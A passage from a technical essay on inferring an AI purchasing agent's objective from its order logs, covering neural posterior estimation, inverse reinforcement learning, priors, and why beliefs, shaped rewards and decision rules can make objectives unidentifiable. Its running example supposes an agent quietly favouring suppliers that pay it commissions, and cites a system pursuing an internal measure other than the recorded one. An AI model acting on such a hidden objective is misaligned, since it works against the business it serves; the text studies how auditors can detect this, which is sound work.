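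In *Training (and pre-training) a Neural Network for Structural Model Estimation*, Wei and Jiang train the network to minimise the squared difference between the true and predicted parameters. The mean minimises expected squared error, so with enough simulations the network returns the posterior mean of the parameters given the data patterns, E(θ | m). The mean doesn't describe the posterior's width or shape, and it can fall between two peaks, as in the ball-throwing example.

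The posterior mean given the full data is E(θ | x, y), where x is the attributes and y is the choices. The network's estimate uses less information than this. The data patterns leave out some of the information in the choices, and the estimate averages over all the simulated attribute tables that could have produced the same patterns, even though the analyst has the real table. The estimate therefore depends on which kinds of attribute table were common in training.

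Using only the patterns has one practical benefit. A company can compute the 164 numbers itself and share them without handing over individual records.

The page *Full-information NNE* (Wei and Jiang, 2026) describes a version that avoids the loss of information. Its network takes the whole dataset as input and is much like the deep sets described earlier. Its estimate converges to the posterior mean given the full data, and a second network can learn the variance. But the training simulations again use the attributes of one real dataset, so the estimator would have to be retrained for a new one.

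For the pretrained version, Wei and Jiang recommend bootstrap standard errors. The software resamples shoppers from the dataset with replacement and applies the network to each new sample. The spread of the resulting estimates is the standard error. In an example on the estimator's website, *Welcome to Pre-trained NNE* (2025), 10,000 shoppers each see 15 products, some of which the retailer highlights. The estimated effect of highlighting on the log of the search cost is −0.113, with a standard error of 0.045 from 50 resamples. Highlighting a product would thus lower its search cost by about 11%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 18%.

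A bootstrap standard error measures how much the estimate would change with a different sample of shoppers. It can differ from the posterior standard deviation, particularly when the data contain little information. Suppose a network returned the posterior mean of the commission weight w under the standard normal prior. For the log with 73 of 100 orders going to the commission-paying supplier, the bootstrap standard error would be 0.21, close to the posterior standard deviation of 0.22. For seven orders out of ten, it would be about 0.46, compared with a posterior standard deviation of 0.56.

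The difference is greatest when the patterns contain no information about a parameter. In the previous section's example, two suppliers take turns paying the higher commission, and the only summary is supplier A's total orders. The posterior mean of w is then 0 for any total. Every resample would therefore give an estimate of 0, and the standard error would be 0, even though the posterior is about as wide as the prior. A user could mistake this lack of information for a precise finding that the agent ignores commissions.

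The published tests don't check how often the intervals contain the true values. For each dataset, they use a single set of true parameters, close to the estimates from the real data, and report the average error. The intervals can be poor even when this error is low. On the laptop data, the average estimate of one weight was −0.489 when the true value was −0.5. This error is small, but it is about a third of the spread between repetitions, which would lower the coverage of an otherwise correct 95% interval to about 93%. Larger datasets would make the spread smaller, so the same bias would lower coverage further.

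### Using a network only for the choice probabilities

Huch and Keane (2026), in *Amortized Inference for Correlated Discrete Choice Models via Equivariant Neural Networks*, use a network only to compute choice probabilities. The analyst then estimates the parameters by ordinary maximum likelihood.

They address a limitation of the logit choice rule, under which the ratio between two options' probabilities never depends on the other options. Suppose an agent splits its orders evenly between suppliers A and B, and a reseller of A's parts enters the market with the same utility. The logit rule predicts that each will get a third of the orders. More plausibly, the reseller would take orders mostly from A and leave B with nearly half. A model can allow this if the random terms for A and the reseller are correlated. But with correlated normal terms and three or more options, the choice probabilities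 have no closed-form formula, so analysts usually estimate them with the GHK simulator.

Huch and Keane trained a network to predict the probability of each option from the options' utilities and the correlations between their random terms. They generated 400,000 combinations of utilities and correlations and simulated a million choices for each. Training on a laptop took 2.8 hours for three options and 14 hours for ten. The network's design guarantees that adding the same amount to every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged, and that each option keeps its probability when the options are relabelled. Training also penalises errors in the slopes of the probabilities, because the optimiser and the standard errors both depend on those slopes.

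To fit a dataset, the analyst computes the utilities from the real attributes and a trial set of weights, gets the probability of each recorded choice from the network, and adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. This uses the real attributes directly, without averaging over simulated ones. The analyst can also add an attribute or change the utility formula without retraining the network. However, each dataset needs its own optimisation, which took about 2 seconds for 1,000 choices among ten options and 144 seconds for 100,000.

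Huch and Keane tested their 95% intervals. With no special structure on the correlations, the intervals contained the true values 93% to 97% of the time, averaged over parameters. With 100,000 choices among ten options, coverage was 93%, the same as for GHK with 250 draws, which took more than twice as long. GHK with 10 draws was faster than the network, but its coverage was only 60%. The network's standard errors were less reliable in small samples. With 1,000 choices among ten options, they averaged 1.87 times the actual spread of the estimates, so the 94% coverage there doesn't mean the standard errors were right.

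Huch and Keane also applied the method to household purchases of laundry detergent. They strongly rejected the assumption that the random terms are uncorrelated, even in a model that let households differ in their tastes. Allowing correlations materially changed the predictions of which products buyers would switch to. They could compare the models because the method keeps the likelihood, which measures how well each model fits the same choices.

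The network's likelihood is still an approximation, and its errors matter more as the data grow. With a fixed network, the estimates converge to the parameter values that maximise this approximate likelihood, which may differ slightly from the true values. Huch and Keane provide standard errors that remain valid, but only for the values to which the estimates converge. An analyst can reduce the remaining bias by starting from the network's estimate and taking a few final steps on a more accurately simulated likelihood. The estimator for search models is trained purely on simulations, so it has no likelihood to use for this correction unless the analyst programs the simulated one that the estimator was built to replace.

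## Building such an estimator for the logs of an AI agent

No one appears to have published an end-to-end test of NPE on the logs of deployed AI agents. An analyst building such an estimator for the purchasing agent has to assemble it from parts that researchers have tested separately, mostly on people and small simulated agents. The BayesFlow library that Kühmichel and colleagues describe covers the software work from building the model to deploying the trained network, so the difficult decisions are about what to put in the simulator.

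### Parameters and priors

Suppose the agent now chooses among several suppliers whose offers differ in price, quality and commission. The utility of offer j is

u_j = −p_j + w_q·q_j + w_c·c_j + t·f_j,

where p_j is the price in percent above the cheapest offer, q_j is a quality score from 1 to 5, and c_j is the commission as a percentage of the order's value. The last term covers position: f_j is 1 for the offer at the top of the list and 0 for the others. The agent chooses by the logit choice rule with noise scale σ.

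The weights and the noise scale σ can't be estimated separately from the choices, so the formula fixes the price weight at −1. The other weights are then amounts of money. If w_c = 2, the agent will accept a price 2% higher for one more point of commission. An update that only makes the agent more consistent changes σ but not the other weights. However, with the price weight fixed, the estimator fails for an agent that ignores price or prefers expensive offers.

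| Parameter | Meaning | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| w_c | Extra price (%) the agent accepts for one more point of commission | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 2 |
| w_q | Extra price (%) the agent accepts for one more point of quality | Normal, mean 5, standard deviation 5 |
| σ | Noise scale, in % of price | Log-normal, median 2, 95% between 0.5 and 8 |
| t | Extra price (%) the agent accepts for the top offer | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 2 |
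| d | Discount (%) the agent expects next week from this week's supplier | Uniform, 0 to 5 |
| β | Discount factor per week | Uniform, 0 to 0.95 |

The manufacturer wants to know w_c and w_q. The other four are nuisance parameters, which the simulations also have to vary. The expected discount d is a belief, and β sets how far ahead the agent plans (about 20 weeks at 0.95). Without these two, the analyst would not have to solve a planning problem, but in the earlier example, ignoring future effects halved the estimated commission weight. If they are included, it may not be possible to estimate them separately from the orders, because both make the agent stay with one supplier.

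Beliefs can also look like preferences. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, studied this with a model of people aiming at a target. Someone who stops short may believe that targets are usually close, or may especially dislike overshooting. In simulated data, the posterior did not distinguish these explanations, and fixing either one at its true value made the estimate of the other more accurate. In a related simulation with a cost of effort, 45 trials at each of two levels of visual uncertainty separated belief from cost better than 90 trials at one level. A purchasing agent may avoid a cheap supplier because it values quality or because it expects late deliveries. The log should distinguish these reasons better if some menus include delivery records and others don't.

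The priors have to be wide because there is little earlier work on what weights AI agents typically have. A wrong prior can make the estimates much less accurate. In *Amortized Inference with User Simulations*, Moon, Oulasvirta and Lee (2023) trained networks to infer the traits of computer users from their behaviour. For a model of touchscreen typing, they trained one network with flat priors and another with priors concentrated around published values. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 when the estimates track the true values perfectly. On simulated users drawn from the flat priors, R² for one trait was 0.95 with the first network and 0.31 with the second. On users drawn from the concentrated priors, R² for another trait was 0.10 with the first network and 0.71 with the second. The concentrated priors also gave better predictions for real users on most measures.

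*PriorGuide* (2025) points out that different analyses call for different priors. Giving the network the width of the prior as an input allows for this but requires more simulations.

### Menus and tasks

The simulator also needs offers for the agent to choose from. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* provides a template. Its mock store displayed eight products in two rows of four, and the experimenters made 500 menus for each product category by randomising the products' positions, tags, prices, ratings and review counts.

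The results show why the simulator needs position effects. A place in the top row raised a product's log-odds by 1.22 for Claude Sonnet 4, 1.05 for GPT-4.1 and 0.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With σ = 2, a price cut of 0.7% to 2.4% would have the same effect. GPT-4.1 also favoured the first column, while Claude preferred the middle two. Position effects remained strong when the models received a ranked list of product data instead of a web page, and telling a model to ignore position did little to reduce them. The simulator should therefore include at least a parameter for the top offer, and would need one for each row and column if the agent reads a grid.

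Like Wei and Jiang, the analyst can take the menus from real records or simulate a broad range of them. Simulated menus make the network reusable, but require more simulations and a larger network. Moon and colleagues tested an estimator on unfamiliar tasks, using a model of people clicking on moving targets. They divided the tasks by target size and speed, trained on one part and tested on the other. R² was 0.29 for one parameter, down from 0.43 when they trained and tested on the same part, and 0.80 for another, down from 0.85. It hardly changed for the remaining two. An estimator can thus become unreliable for one weight while still working for the others.

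For the purchasing agent, reasonable ranges would be two to eight suppliers and 50 to 2,000 orders per log. The correlation between price and commission should vary too, since a supplier that pays commissions may charge more to cover them.

### What stands in for the agent

To simulate choices, the analyst could use a formula, agents trained by reinforcement learning, or language models with known objectives. *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control* (2026) warns that standard methods may fail sharply when there is a simulation gap, which here means that the simulated choices differ from the real agent's.

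The compute needed to simulate each choice matters because the network needs so many examples. Frazier and colleagues calculated a minimum of 178,000 datasets for a five-parameter problem. At 1,000 orders per log, that would mean simulating 178 million choices.

With the utility formula and the logit choice rule, a laptop can simulate that many one-shot choices in minutes, and the analyst knows the true parameters. Simulation is slower when the agent plans, because each new set of parameters is a new decision problem. Straub and colleagues avoided solving each problem separately by spending 10 minutes training a network that takes the parameters and an observation as inputs and returns the best action. They used the simulated person's cost function as the training loss, so they didn't need solved examples.

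A real agent may not follow a formula, but there is some evidence that the logit choice rule is a reasonable start. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* found that GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheapest of otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when the price difference was small, and that models made fewer errors as the difference grew. The logit rule predicts both the errors and their decline, but so would many other rules.

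Reinforcement learning replaces the formula with agents that have learned by trial and error to pursue a reward. The analyst writes the reward function and so knows it exactly, but an agent may not have learned to maximise it, or may be unable to. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained agents to find a preferred object in a small maze. Some couldn't see the maze, and their behaviour didn't reveal which object they had been rewarded for reaching. If the aim is to learn which weights best account for an agent's choices, the trained reward would be a misleading label for agents like these.

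Training a separate agent for each reward function would also be slow, since 178,000 agents at ten minutes each would take more than three years on one machine. Moon and colleagues instead trained a single policy (a rule for choosing actions) that takes the parameters as inputs. They used it to simulate 67 million menu searches across 262,000 sets of parameters in 1.5 hours on 16 processor cores.

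Language models resemble the deployed agent most closely, but they are the most expensive option. At a tenth of a cent per call, 178 million choices would cost $178,000. Their true parameters are also the least certain, because a model told to pursue an objective may not do so reliably.

Fine-tuning gives more control. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, each with random weights on five attributes. "Macbeth", for example, always chose between condos. The training data contained 50 choices per character and never stated the weights. The researchers then estimated each model's weights from 50 new choices per character. The estimates had a correlation of 0.84 with the intended weights for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. Estimation error probably explains some of the gap from a perfect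 correlation, because 50 choices aren't many for estimating five weights.

An analyst using such models must decide which weights to treat as true. A network trained on the weights intended in fine-tuning would learn to infer those, which may differ from how the model actually chooses. Weights fitted to a few thousand extra choices per model would be closer to the effective reward parameters. But fitting them requires a choice rule, so the labels would depend on the same kind of formula the language models were meant to replace.

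| Stand-in | Cost of 178 million choices | How well the analyst knows the true parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Minutes on a laptop, longer with planning | Exactly |
| Reinforcement-learning agents | About 4 hours at the speed Moon and colleagues reached, plus training the policy | Exactly for the reward, but the agent may not maximise it |
| Language models | $178,000 at a tenth of a cent per call | Approximately (correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 after fine-tuning) |

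With a limited budget, it is probably best to train the network on choices from the formula and keep the language models for testing. A hundred fine-tuned objectives with 1,000 orders each would require 100,000 calls, or about $100 at the same price, plus the cost of fine-tuning. A hundred objectives are far too few to train the network, but enough to test whether its estimates stay accurate on choices that don't come from the formula.

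### Encoding the log and reporting the posterior

The log becomes a table with one row per offer, showing the offer's price, quality, commission and position, and whether the agent chose it. The encoder first combines the offers in each order, then combines the orders.

If the agent's objective includes regular-customer discounts, each choice depends on earlier ones. The analyst can still use an encoder that ignores the order of the choices by adding a column for the previous week's supplier. Given that column and the parameters, each choice is independent of the earlier ones. This is simpler than training a network to read sequences, but it fails if the agent's choices depend on more of the history than the previous week's supplier.

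How the estimator combines orders also matters. Rabinowitz and colleagues summed the encoded episodes of an agent's past behaviour, while *ToMCAT* (2025), which uses a similar network to model teammates, averages them. A sum also reflects the length of the log, whereas an analyst who uses an average has to supply the length separately.

Processing full records takes more computation than processing summaries. Moon and colleagues' menu-search network used only the means and standard deviations of completion times, and took 10 hours to train. Their network for the clicking task took every cursor path as input and needed 30 hours. The full records are worth the extra computation here, because a hand-made summary could easily leave out how the agent's choices vary with the commission.

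Each log should cover only one version of the model and one set of instructions. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model went from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top row. Pooling logs from both versions would produce an average that describes neither. Splitting the log leaves fewer orders for each estimate, and the number needed depends on the parameter. In the typing task, Moon and colleagues needed at least 16 trials to estimate one trait with nearly the best achievable accuracy, and 128 for another.

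A normalising flow over all six parameters is a sensible default for the output. A density for w_c and w_q alone would be easier to learn, but it would not show any trade-off between those weights and the agent's beliefs. A network that returns only point estimates would give no posterior and save very little time. In the typing task, such a network was about as accurate as the flow and took 5 milliseconds instead of 15.

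Amortisation can be worthwhile even for a firm with few logs, because it makes calibration tests practical, as *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) notes.

### How close existing systems come

The established alternative, Bayesian IRL, has to start again with each log. It usually assumes that the agent chooses by applying the logit choice rule to Q-values. The original algorithm proposes a reward function, solves the decision problem to get the Q-values, checks how well they explain the choices, and repeats this thousands of times.

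Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this much faster by proposing Q-values instead. Rearranging the value equation gives the reward directly:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − β Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′).

In a maze with 144 states, the time for each effectively independent draw from the posterior fell from 246 seconds to 0.77 seconds. On harder control tasks, a run still took 2 to 19 hours. At that speed, the firm with 600 logs a year would need 50 to 475 days of processor time a year. A faster approximate method took 1 to 5 minutes on the same tasks, but in a small maze its posterior was far too narrow and gave the true rewards of the goal and the hazard extremely low probability.

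*KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses choices made under known reward functions to estimate the likelihood for a new task. It estimates how probable a choice is under a candidate reward function from similar choices in the training data, giving more weight to those made under similar rewards. It can reuse the training data, but it amortises neither the posterior nor the policy, because it has to sample a new posterior for each task.

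The method works best with few parameters. In a 5×5 maze with a separate reward for each of the 25 squares, it found the goal but got some of the other rewards wrong. In a 10×10 maze where the reward depended on only two weights, it recovered their signs and relative sizes. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, it learned from four known reward functions. With fewer than 1,000 observed choices, policies based on its estimates did as well as or better than those based on the faster approximate method. However, the proof that the method converges requires known rewards that cover the range of possible ones, which four can't do. The experiments also focus on whether the posterior concentrates near the truth, which doesn't establish that its intervals are calibrated.

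Straub and colleagues amortise the simulated person's policy, then use MCMC to compute the posterior for each dataset, which took 10 seconds for 60 trials. On 100 simulated datasets, the estimates were as accurate as those based on the exact solution. At 10 seconds each, 600 logs would take less than two hours, so this approach is a serious alternative to NPE. It would even suit the purchasing agent described so far, because the logit choice rule gives the probability of every order. NPE is the better choice when that probability is hard to calculate, for instance if the agent opens only some of the offers and the log doesn't record which.

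The system of Moon and colleagues is the closest precedent, because it amortises the posterior as well as the policy. For menu search, it took about 10 milliseconds to fit data from 18 people, compared with 37 hours for an earlier method based on ABC. For typing, it fitted 1,057 people separately in 20 seconds. In the clicking task, the researchers could also compare the estimates with separate measurements of 20 people's abilities:

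| Parameter | R² on simulated users | R² on real users |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in visual perception | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Noise in movement | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Precision of internal clock | 0.67 | 0.61 |

The largest drop was for the parameter that the network had estimated best in simulation. The separate measurements also contain errors, and 20 people is a small sample, but a high R² on simulated data clearly does not guarantee accuracy on real behaviour. For the purchasing agent, the fine-tuned language models would serve the same purpose as these measurements.

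Rabinowitz and colleagues trained an amortised predictor of behaviour on 120 reinforcement-learning agents and tested it on 120 others. The network uses an agent's past episodes to predict the agent's next action and which object the agent will reach, without having to infer a reward function. The test agents had the same types of vision and memory and the same four possible goals as the training agents, so the test is weak evidence of how well the network would handle unfamiliar objectives. In a simpler experiment with agents that acted at random, predictions were worse for kinds of agent that weren't in the training data. A network like this could help the manufacturer predict next week's order without assuming a utility formula, but it wouldn't estimate how much the commission influenced the choice.

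## What choices cannot reveal about an objective

Even with an endless log of the purchasing agent's orders and a network that returned the exact posterior, the manufacturer couldn't answer some questions about the agent's objective, because different objectives can lead to exactly the same choices. A parameter is identified if unlimited data from the assumed model would single out one value for it. A longer log gives a better estimate of an identified parameter, but can't settle the value of one that isn't identified.

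For example, doubling the noise scale from the earlier sections along with every weight leaves the choices unchanged, so the log can reveal only the ratios between the weights and the noise scale.

Noise in the choices also helps the analyst. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that an agent following the logit choice rule reveals more about its reward function than one that always takes the best option. Its error rate shows how strongly it prefers an option, whereas perfect choices show only which option it prefers. They note that for pairwise comparisons, such as a choice between two suppliers for an order, this extra information depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Assuming the wrong decision rule can therefore distort the estimated sizes of the weights.

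### Beliefs that look like values

Suppose the offers don't include delivery records, so the agent relies on its own expectations. An on-time delivery is worth v to the agent, and the agent expects each point of commission to raise the probability of on-time delivery by b. The commission-paying supplier's utility advantage is then

wg + vbg = (w + vb)g.

An agent with w = 1 and b = 0 values the commission and has no view about reliability. An agent with w = 0, v = 10 and b = 0.1 doesn't care about the commission but thinks suppliers who pay more deliver more reliably. At a gap of g, the commission-paying supplier has an advantage of g for both agents, so their choice probabilities match at every gap. Both give that supplier 73% of orders at a gap of 1 and 88% at a gap of 2.

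Varying the commission would let the analyst tell the two agents apart if the second agent's belief had a different form. Suppose that agent thought a commission-paying supplier was 10 percentage points more reliable regardless of the rate the supplier paid. It would then still send that supplier 73% of its orders when the gap rose to 2.

The manufacturer would want to know which agent it has, because the remedies differ. If it added records showing that both suppliers are equally reliable, and the agent trusted the records, the second agent would go back to splitting its orders evenly, but the first would still send 73% to the commission-paying supplier.

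Economists usually assume that beliefs are accurate, which can give the wrong answer here. If the suppliers really are equally reliable, this assumption sets b to 0, and the analyst reports w = 1 even for the agent that ignores commissions. The analyst could instead assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite Anderson and colleagues (2025), who estimated what professional tennis players believe about where to serve by assuming that a server wants only to win the game. A purchasing agent's reward is rarely that obvious. The analyst could also ask a language model what it expects, but its answer may not match the expectations behind its choices.

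### Rewards now and rewards later

When choices have later consequences, an analyst can also confuse an immediate reward with a future one. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described the general pattern in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called a potential. Every time the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

βΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

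to its reward, where β is the discount factor. These additions cancel over time, because whatever the agent gains on entering a state it gives back on leaving. All that remains is −Φ of the starting state, which the agent can't change. Potential-based shaping therefore never changes which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change is safe without further assumptions about the decision problem.

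Two states are enough to show the effect in the purchasing agent. In state C, its last order went to the commission-paying supplier, so the manufacturer is that supplier's current customer. In state O, its last order went to the other supplier. The commission gap is always 1, β is 0.9, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for each order with the commission-paying supplier. Let Φ(C) = −1.11 and Φ(O) = 0.

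| State | Order goes to | Original reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Commission-paying supplier | 1 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| C | Other supplier | 0 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| O | Commission-paying supplier | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| O | Other supplier | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the shaped reward, the agent gets 1.11 in every week that starts with the manufacturer as the commission-paying supplier's current customer, and nothing for the order itself. Ordering from that supplier now secures 1.11 next week, which is worth 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 today. The agent therefore sends that supplier 73% of orders under either reward. With other values of Φ(C), the immediate reward for choosing the commission-paying supplier over the other could be any number, including a negative one.

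Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how large the set of matching rewards is for a logit agent when the analyst knows the noise scale, the discount factor and the transition probabilities. The analyst can pick any value for each state and find exactly one reward function that produces both those values and the observed choices. The example has four rewards to infer but only two independent choice probabilities, one for each state, so two numbers remain free. One matching reward is always the logarithm of the choice probabilities, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the analyst has found the right reward.

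The discount factor adds to the ambiguity. An agent with β = 0.5 that gets 2 for being a current customer behaves just like the one with β = 0.9 that gets 1.11, because β times that amount is 1 in both cases.

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, derived exactly how far such models are from being identified. Econometricians usually solve this by fixing the discount factor, the distribution of the random terms, and the reward of one action in each state. Rust's bus-engine model, for example, needs such a restriction to determine the replacement cost. In the two-state example, setting the reward for ordering from the other supplier to 0 in both states leaves only the original reward. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". If the agent actually valued being a current customer, the estimate would be wrong but still fit the choices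 perfectly.

The assumption that one action's reward is known is easier to defend when that action ends the process. Rawat and Rust cite work by Lee and colleagues (2026) on readers of serialised fiction, who neither pay nor gain anything once they stop reading. A purchasing agent that has to keep a factory supplied cannot stop.

A simple reward formula can have the same effect without the analyst noticing. The utility formula in the previous section has no term for being a current customer, so it rules out the shaped reward in advance. An estimator trained with it could return a narrow posterior for the commission weight partly because of the formula.

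### Objectives and mistakes

So far, the analyst has known how the agent turns its reward into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were writing about human preferences, but their argument also applies to other agents. They describe an agent as a reward function combined with a planner, and the analyst sees only the behaviour that the two produce. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour, and it includes all the agent's biases and errors.

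Behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function, because any behaviour is compatible with any reward function given a suitable planner. One such planner always produces the observed behaviour, whatever the reward function is.

Preferring simple explanations does not rule out useless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function, and they show that some useless explanations are about as simple as possible. One combines the planner that ignores its reward with a reward of zero. Another combines a planner that maximises immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else. Both take only a few lines of code beyond a description of the behaviour, and no explanation can be much shorter than that description.

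Every sensible explanation also has a counterpart that reverses both the sign of the objective and the agent's tendency to choose what it values more. An agent with w = −1 that tends to choose what it values less would send 73% of orders to the commission-paying supplier, just like an ordinary agent with w = 1. The two explanations are almost equally simple.

These results hold for programming languages in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the useless ones, because a full account of human biases would need a lot of detail. Even if this conjecture is false, a preference for simplicity would not distinguish the sensible explanation from its mirror image.

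The argument is less damaging to NPE than it sounds, because the assumptions needed to answer it can be modest. The simulator has to turn weights into choices, so it always includes a planner, which the analyst has to justify with something other than the log. Assuming that an agent instructed to save money doesn't prefer to pay more for an identical part is enough to rule out the mirror image. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that, with a few such assumptions, the rest could be inferred from enough data.

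The mirror image makes the same predictions as the ordinary explanation in every setting, so it also does no harm if the manufacturer only wants to predict orders. But it would be harmful if someone trained a new, competent agent to maximise the inferred reward.

### Observing the agent in a second setting

A shaped reward, unlike the mirror image, can lead to different choices from the original reward when the consequences of actions change. Suppose the suppliers reset their customer accounts every week, so that each week started in state O whatever the agent had ordered. An agent with the original reward would still send 73% of its orders to the commission-paying supplier, but an agent with the shaped reward would gain nothing by favoring that supplier and would split its orders evenly.

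Cao and colleagues prove more generally that a logit agent's reward is identified up to a constant if the analyst observes the agent with the same reward under two discount factors, or in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when two environments are too similar. Identification fails if the analyst can get the same shaped reward in both by shaping the original reward with a different potential in each. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments and to agents that differ only in their discount factors.

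Two environments can differ enough to identify the reward in theory but still be too similar to do so in practice. If the suppliers reset accounts in only 1% of weeks, the agent with the shaped reward would choose the commission-paying supplier 72.9% of the time instead of 73.1%. Even if the analyst knew the original probability exactly, they would need about 200,000 orders for this difference to reach two standard errors. With weekly resets, about 20 orders would be enough. Cao and colleagues make the general point that the equations determining the reward have to be well conditioned, or small errors in the estimated choice probabilities will become large errors in the reward.

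According to Skalse and colleagues, the ambiguity from shaping is harmless when computing the best policy in the same environment, because every shaped reward has the same best policy. Using the reward in a new environment is riskier, especially if rewards can depend on what happens after the action. Suppose a supplier delivers on time 90% of the time. A reward of 1 for each on-time delivery then leads to the same choices as a reward of 0.9 for every order, late or not. If punctuality falls to 50%, the average reward per order falls to 0.5 in the first case but stays at 0.9 in the second.

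Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function can fit the old data perfectly and still imply any expected reward for an action whose consequences differ in the new environment. The analyst can prevent this by assuming that rewards depend only on the state and the action, but reward functions that differ only by shaping would still fit the data equally well.

These results all assume that the agent's decision rule is known, so they don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann. They show that once the analyst has accepted a decision rule, a well-chosen second setting can remove much of the remaining ambiguity. Such settings are fairly easy to create for a purchasing agent. For example, the manufacturer could tell the agent that an order is the last one before the factory closes. If the agent believes this, it should remove any later reward.

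### Predicting the agent outside the observed setting

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study a case that is easier in one respect, because the observer can see the utility the agent is maximising. The observer doesn't know the agent's world model, meaning its beliefs about what causes what. They assume that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the setting where the observer has watched it, and ask which decisions the observer can rule out after something changes.

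In Bellot and colleagues' main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure is sometimes high and sometimes low. The system is then deployed on patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that match all the earlier data exactly. For the new patients, the first model gives success rates of 20% for treatment 0 and 80% for treatment 1, while the second gives 80% and 40%. An observer can't know which model the system has learned, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose.

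They also derive the exact condition under which the observer can rule out a decision after a variable is fixed at a known value. The condition is more likely to hold if that value was common in the earlier data. It fails in the example, where the expected advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0 ranges from −0.4 to 0.8 across the world models that fit the data. Observing the agent in further settings narrows such ranges. If the agent knows that something has changed but the change could be anything, the observer can't rule out any decision.

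The manufacturer can infer less because it doesn't observe the agent's utility. Bellot and colleagues consider a system that pursues an internal measure of health instead of the recorded one. If the internal measure indicates health at least 90% of the time when the recorded one does, the lower limit on treatment 1's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the manufacturer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the limit falls to −1, the lowest possible value.

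These are worst-case limits. They allow for every world model that fits the data, however odd, without accounting for how likely each one is. Knowing something about the causes at work can narrow the limits. An NPE posterior does assign probabilities to the possibilities, but where the data can't distinguish them, those probabilities come from the prior.

### A calibrated posterior that returns the prior

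In the reliability example, let k = vb be the effect of the agent's belief, so that the commission-paying supplier's advantage is (w + k)g. Suppose the analyst gives w and k independent standard normal priors and trains a perfect network on the simulations. From an endless log, the analyst would learn that w + k = 1 but nothing about w − k. The posterior for w − k would therefore be the same as its prior, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.41.

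The posterior for w by itself has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.71, so its 95% interval runs from −0.89 to 1.89. The agent may value commissions highly, ignore them or avoid them. With only 100 orders, the standard deviation would be 0.72, so the first 100 orders contain almost everything the log can reveal about w.

Like a network that always returns the prior, this one would pass any calibration test. But its answer depends on how strong the analyst expects beliefs about reliability to be:

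| Prior standard deviation of k | Posterior mean of w | 95% interval for w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no belief in the simulator) | 1.00 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.80 to 1.19 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.89 to 1.89 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −1.76 to 1.96 |

All four rows show results for the same infinitely long log, and each estimator is calibrated on its own simulations. The first row is the most tempting to accept because it has the simplest simulator and the most definite answer.

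Posterior contraction, the share of the prior variance that the data remove, can also mislead when the analyst checks one parameter at a time. In the third row it is 0.5 for w, which suggests that the log is moderately informative, but it is 0 for w − k. The analyst should look for the combination of parameters with the least contraction, using standard linear algebra on the prior and posterior covariance matrices. In the six-parameter estimator of the previous section, the agent's expected discount and its discount factor are likely to form such a combination.

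A bootstrap standard error would again hide the problem. With 10,000 orders, a network that returned only the posterior mean would estimate w at 0.50, with a standard error of about 0.01. That estimate is wrong both for the agent that values the commission (w = 1) and for the one that doesn't (w = 0).

### What is still worth reporting

Some quantities are the same for every objective that fits the log, so the analyst can report them with confidence. Ratios of weights are the same for every noise scale. In the reliability example, w + k is identified, and it measures how strongly the agent's orders respond to the commission, whatever the reason.

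Predicted choices are often identified too. Every pair of values with w + k = 1 predicts that the commission-paying supplier will get 88% of orders if the gap rises to 2. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that, for a logit agent, this extends to sequential problems in which the reward isn't identified. If the manufacturer removed a supplier from the list, the analyst could still predict how the agent would divide its orders among the others. The analyst could also calculate how much better one policy is than another by the agent's own standards. Both results require the transition probabilities and the discount factor to stay the same.

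To check whether a prediction is identified, the analyst can calculate it for each of many draws from the posterior. If the results agree, the analyst can rely on the prediction even when the weights are very uncertain. For an order at a gap of 2, every draw gives 88%. For an order at a gap of 1 after the agent has learned that both suppliers are equally reliable, 95% of the draws give predictions between 29% and 87%. The analyst should report that range or run the experiment.

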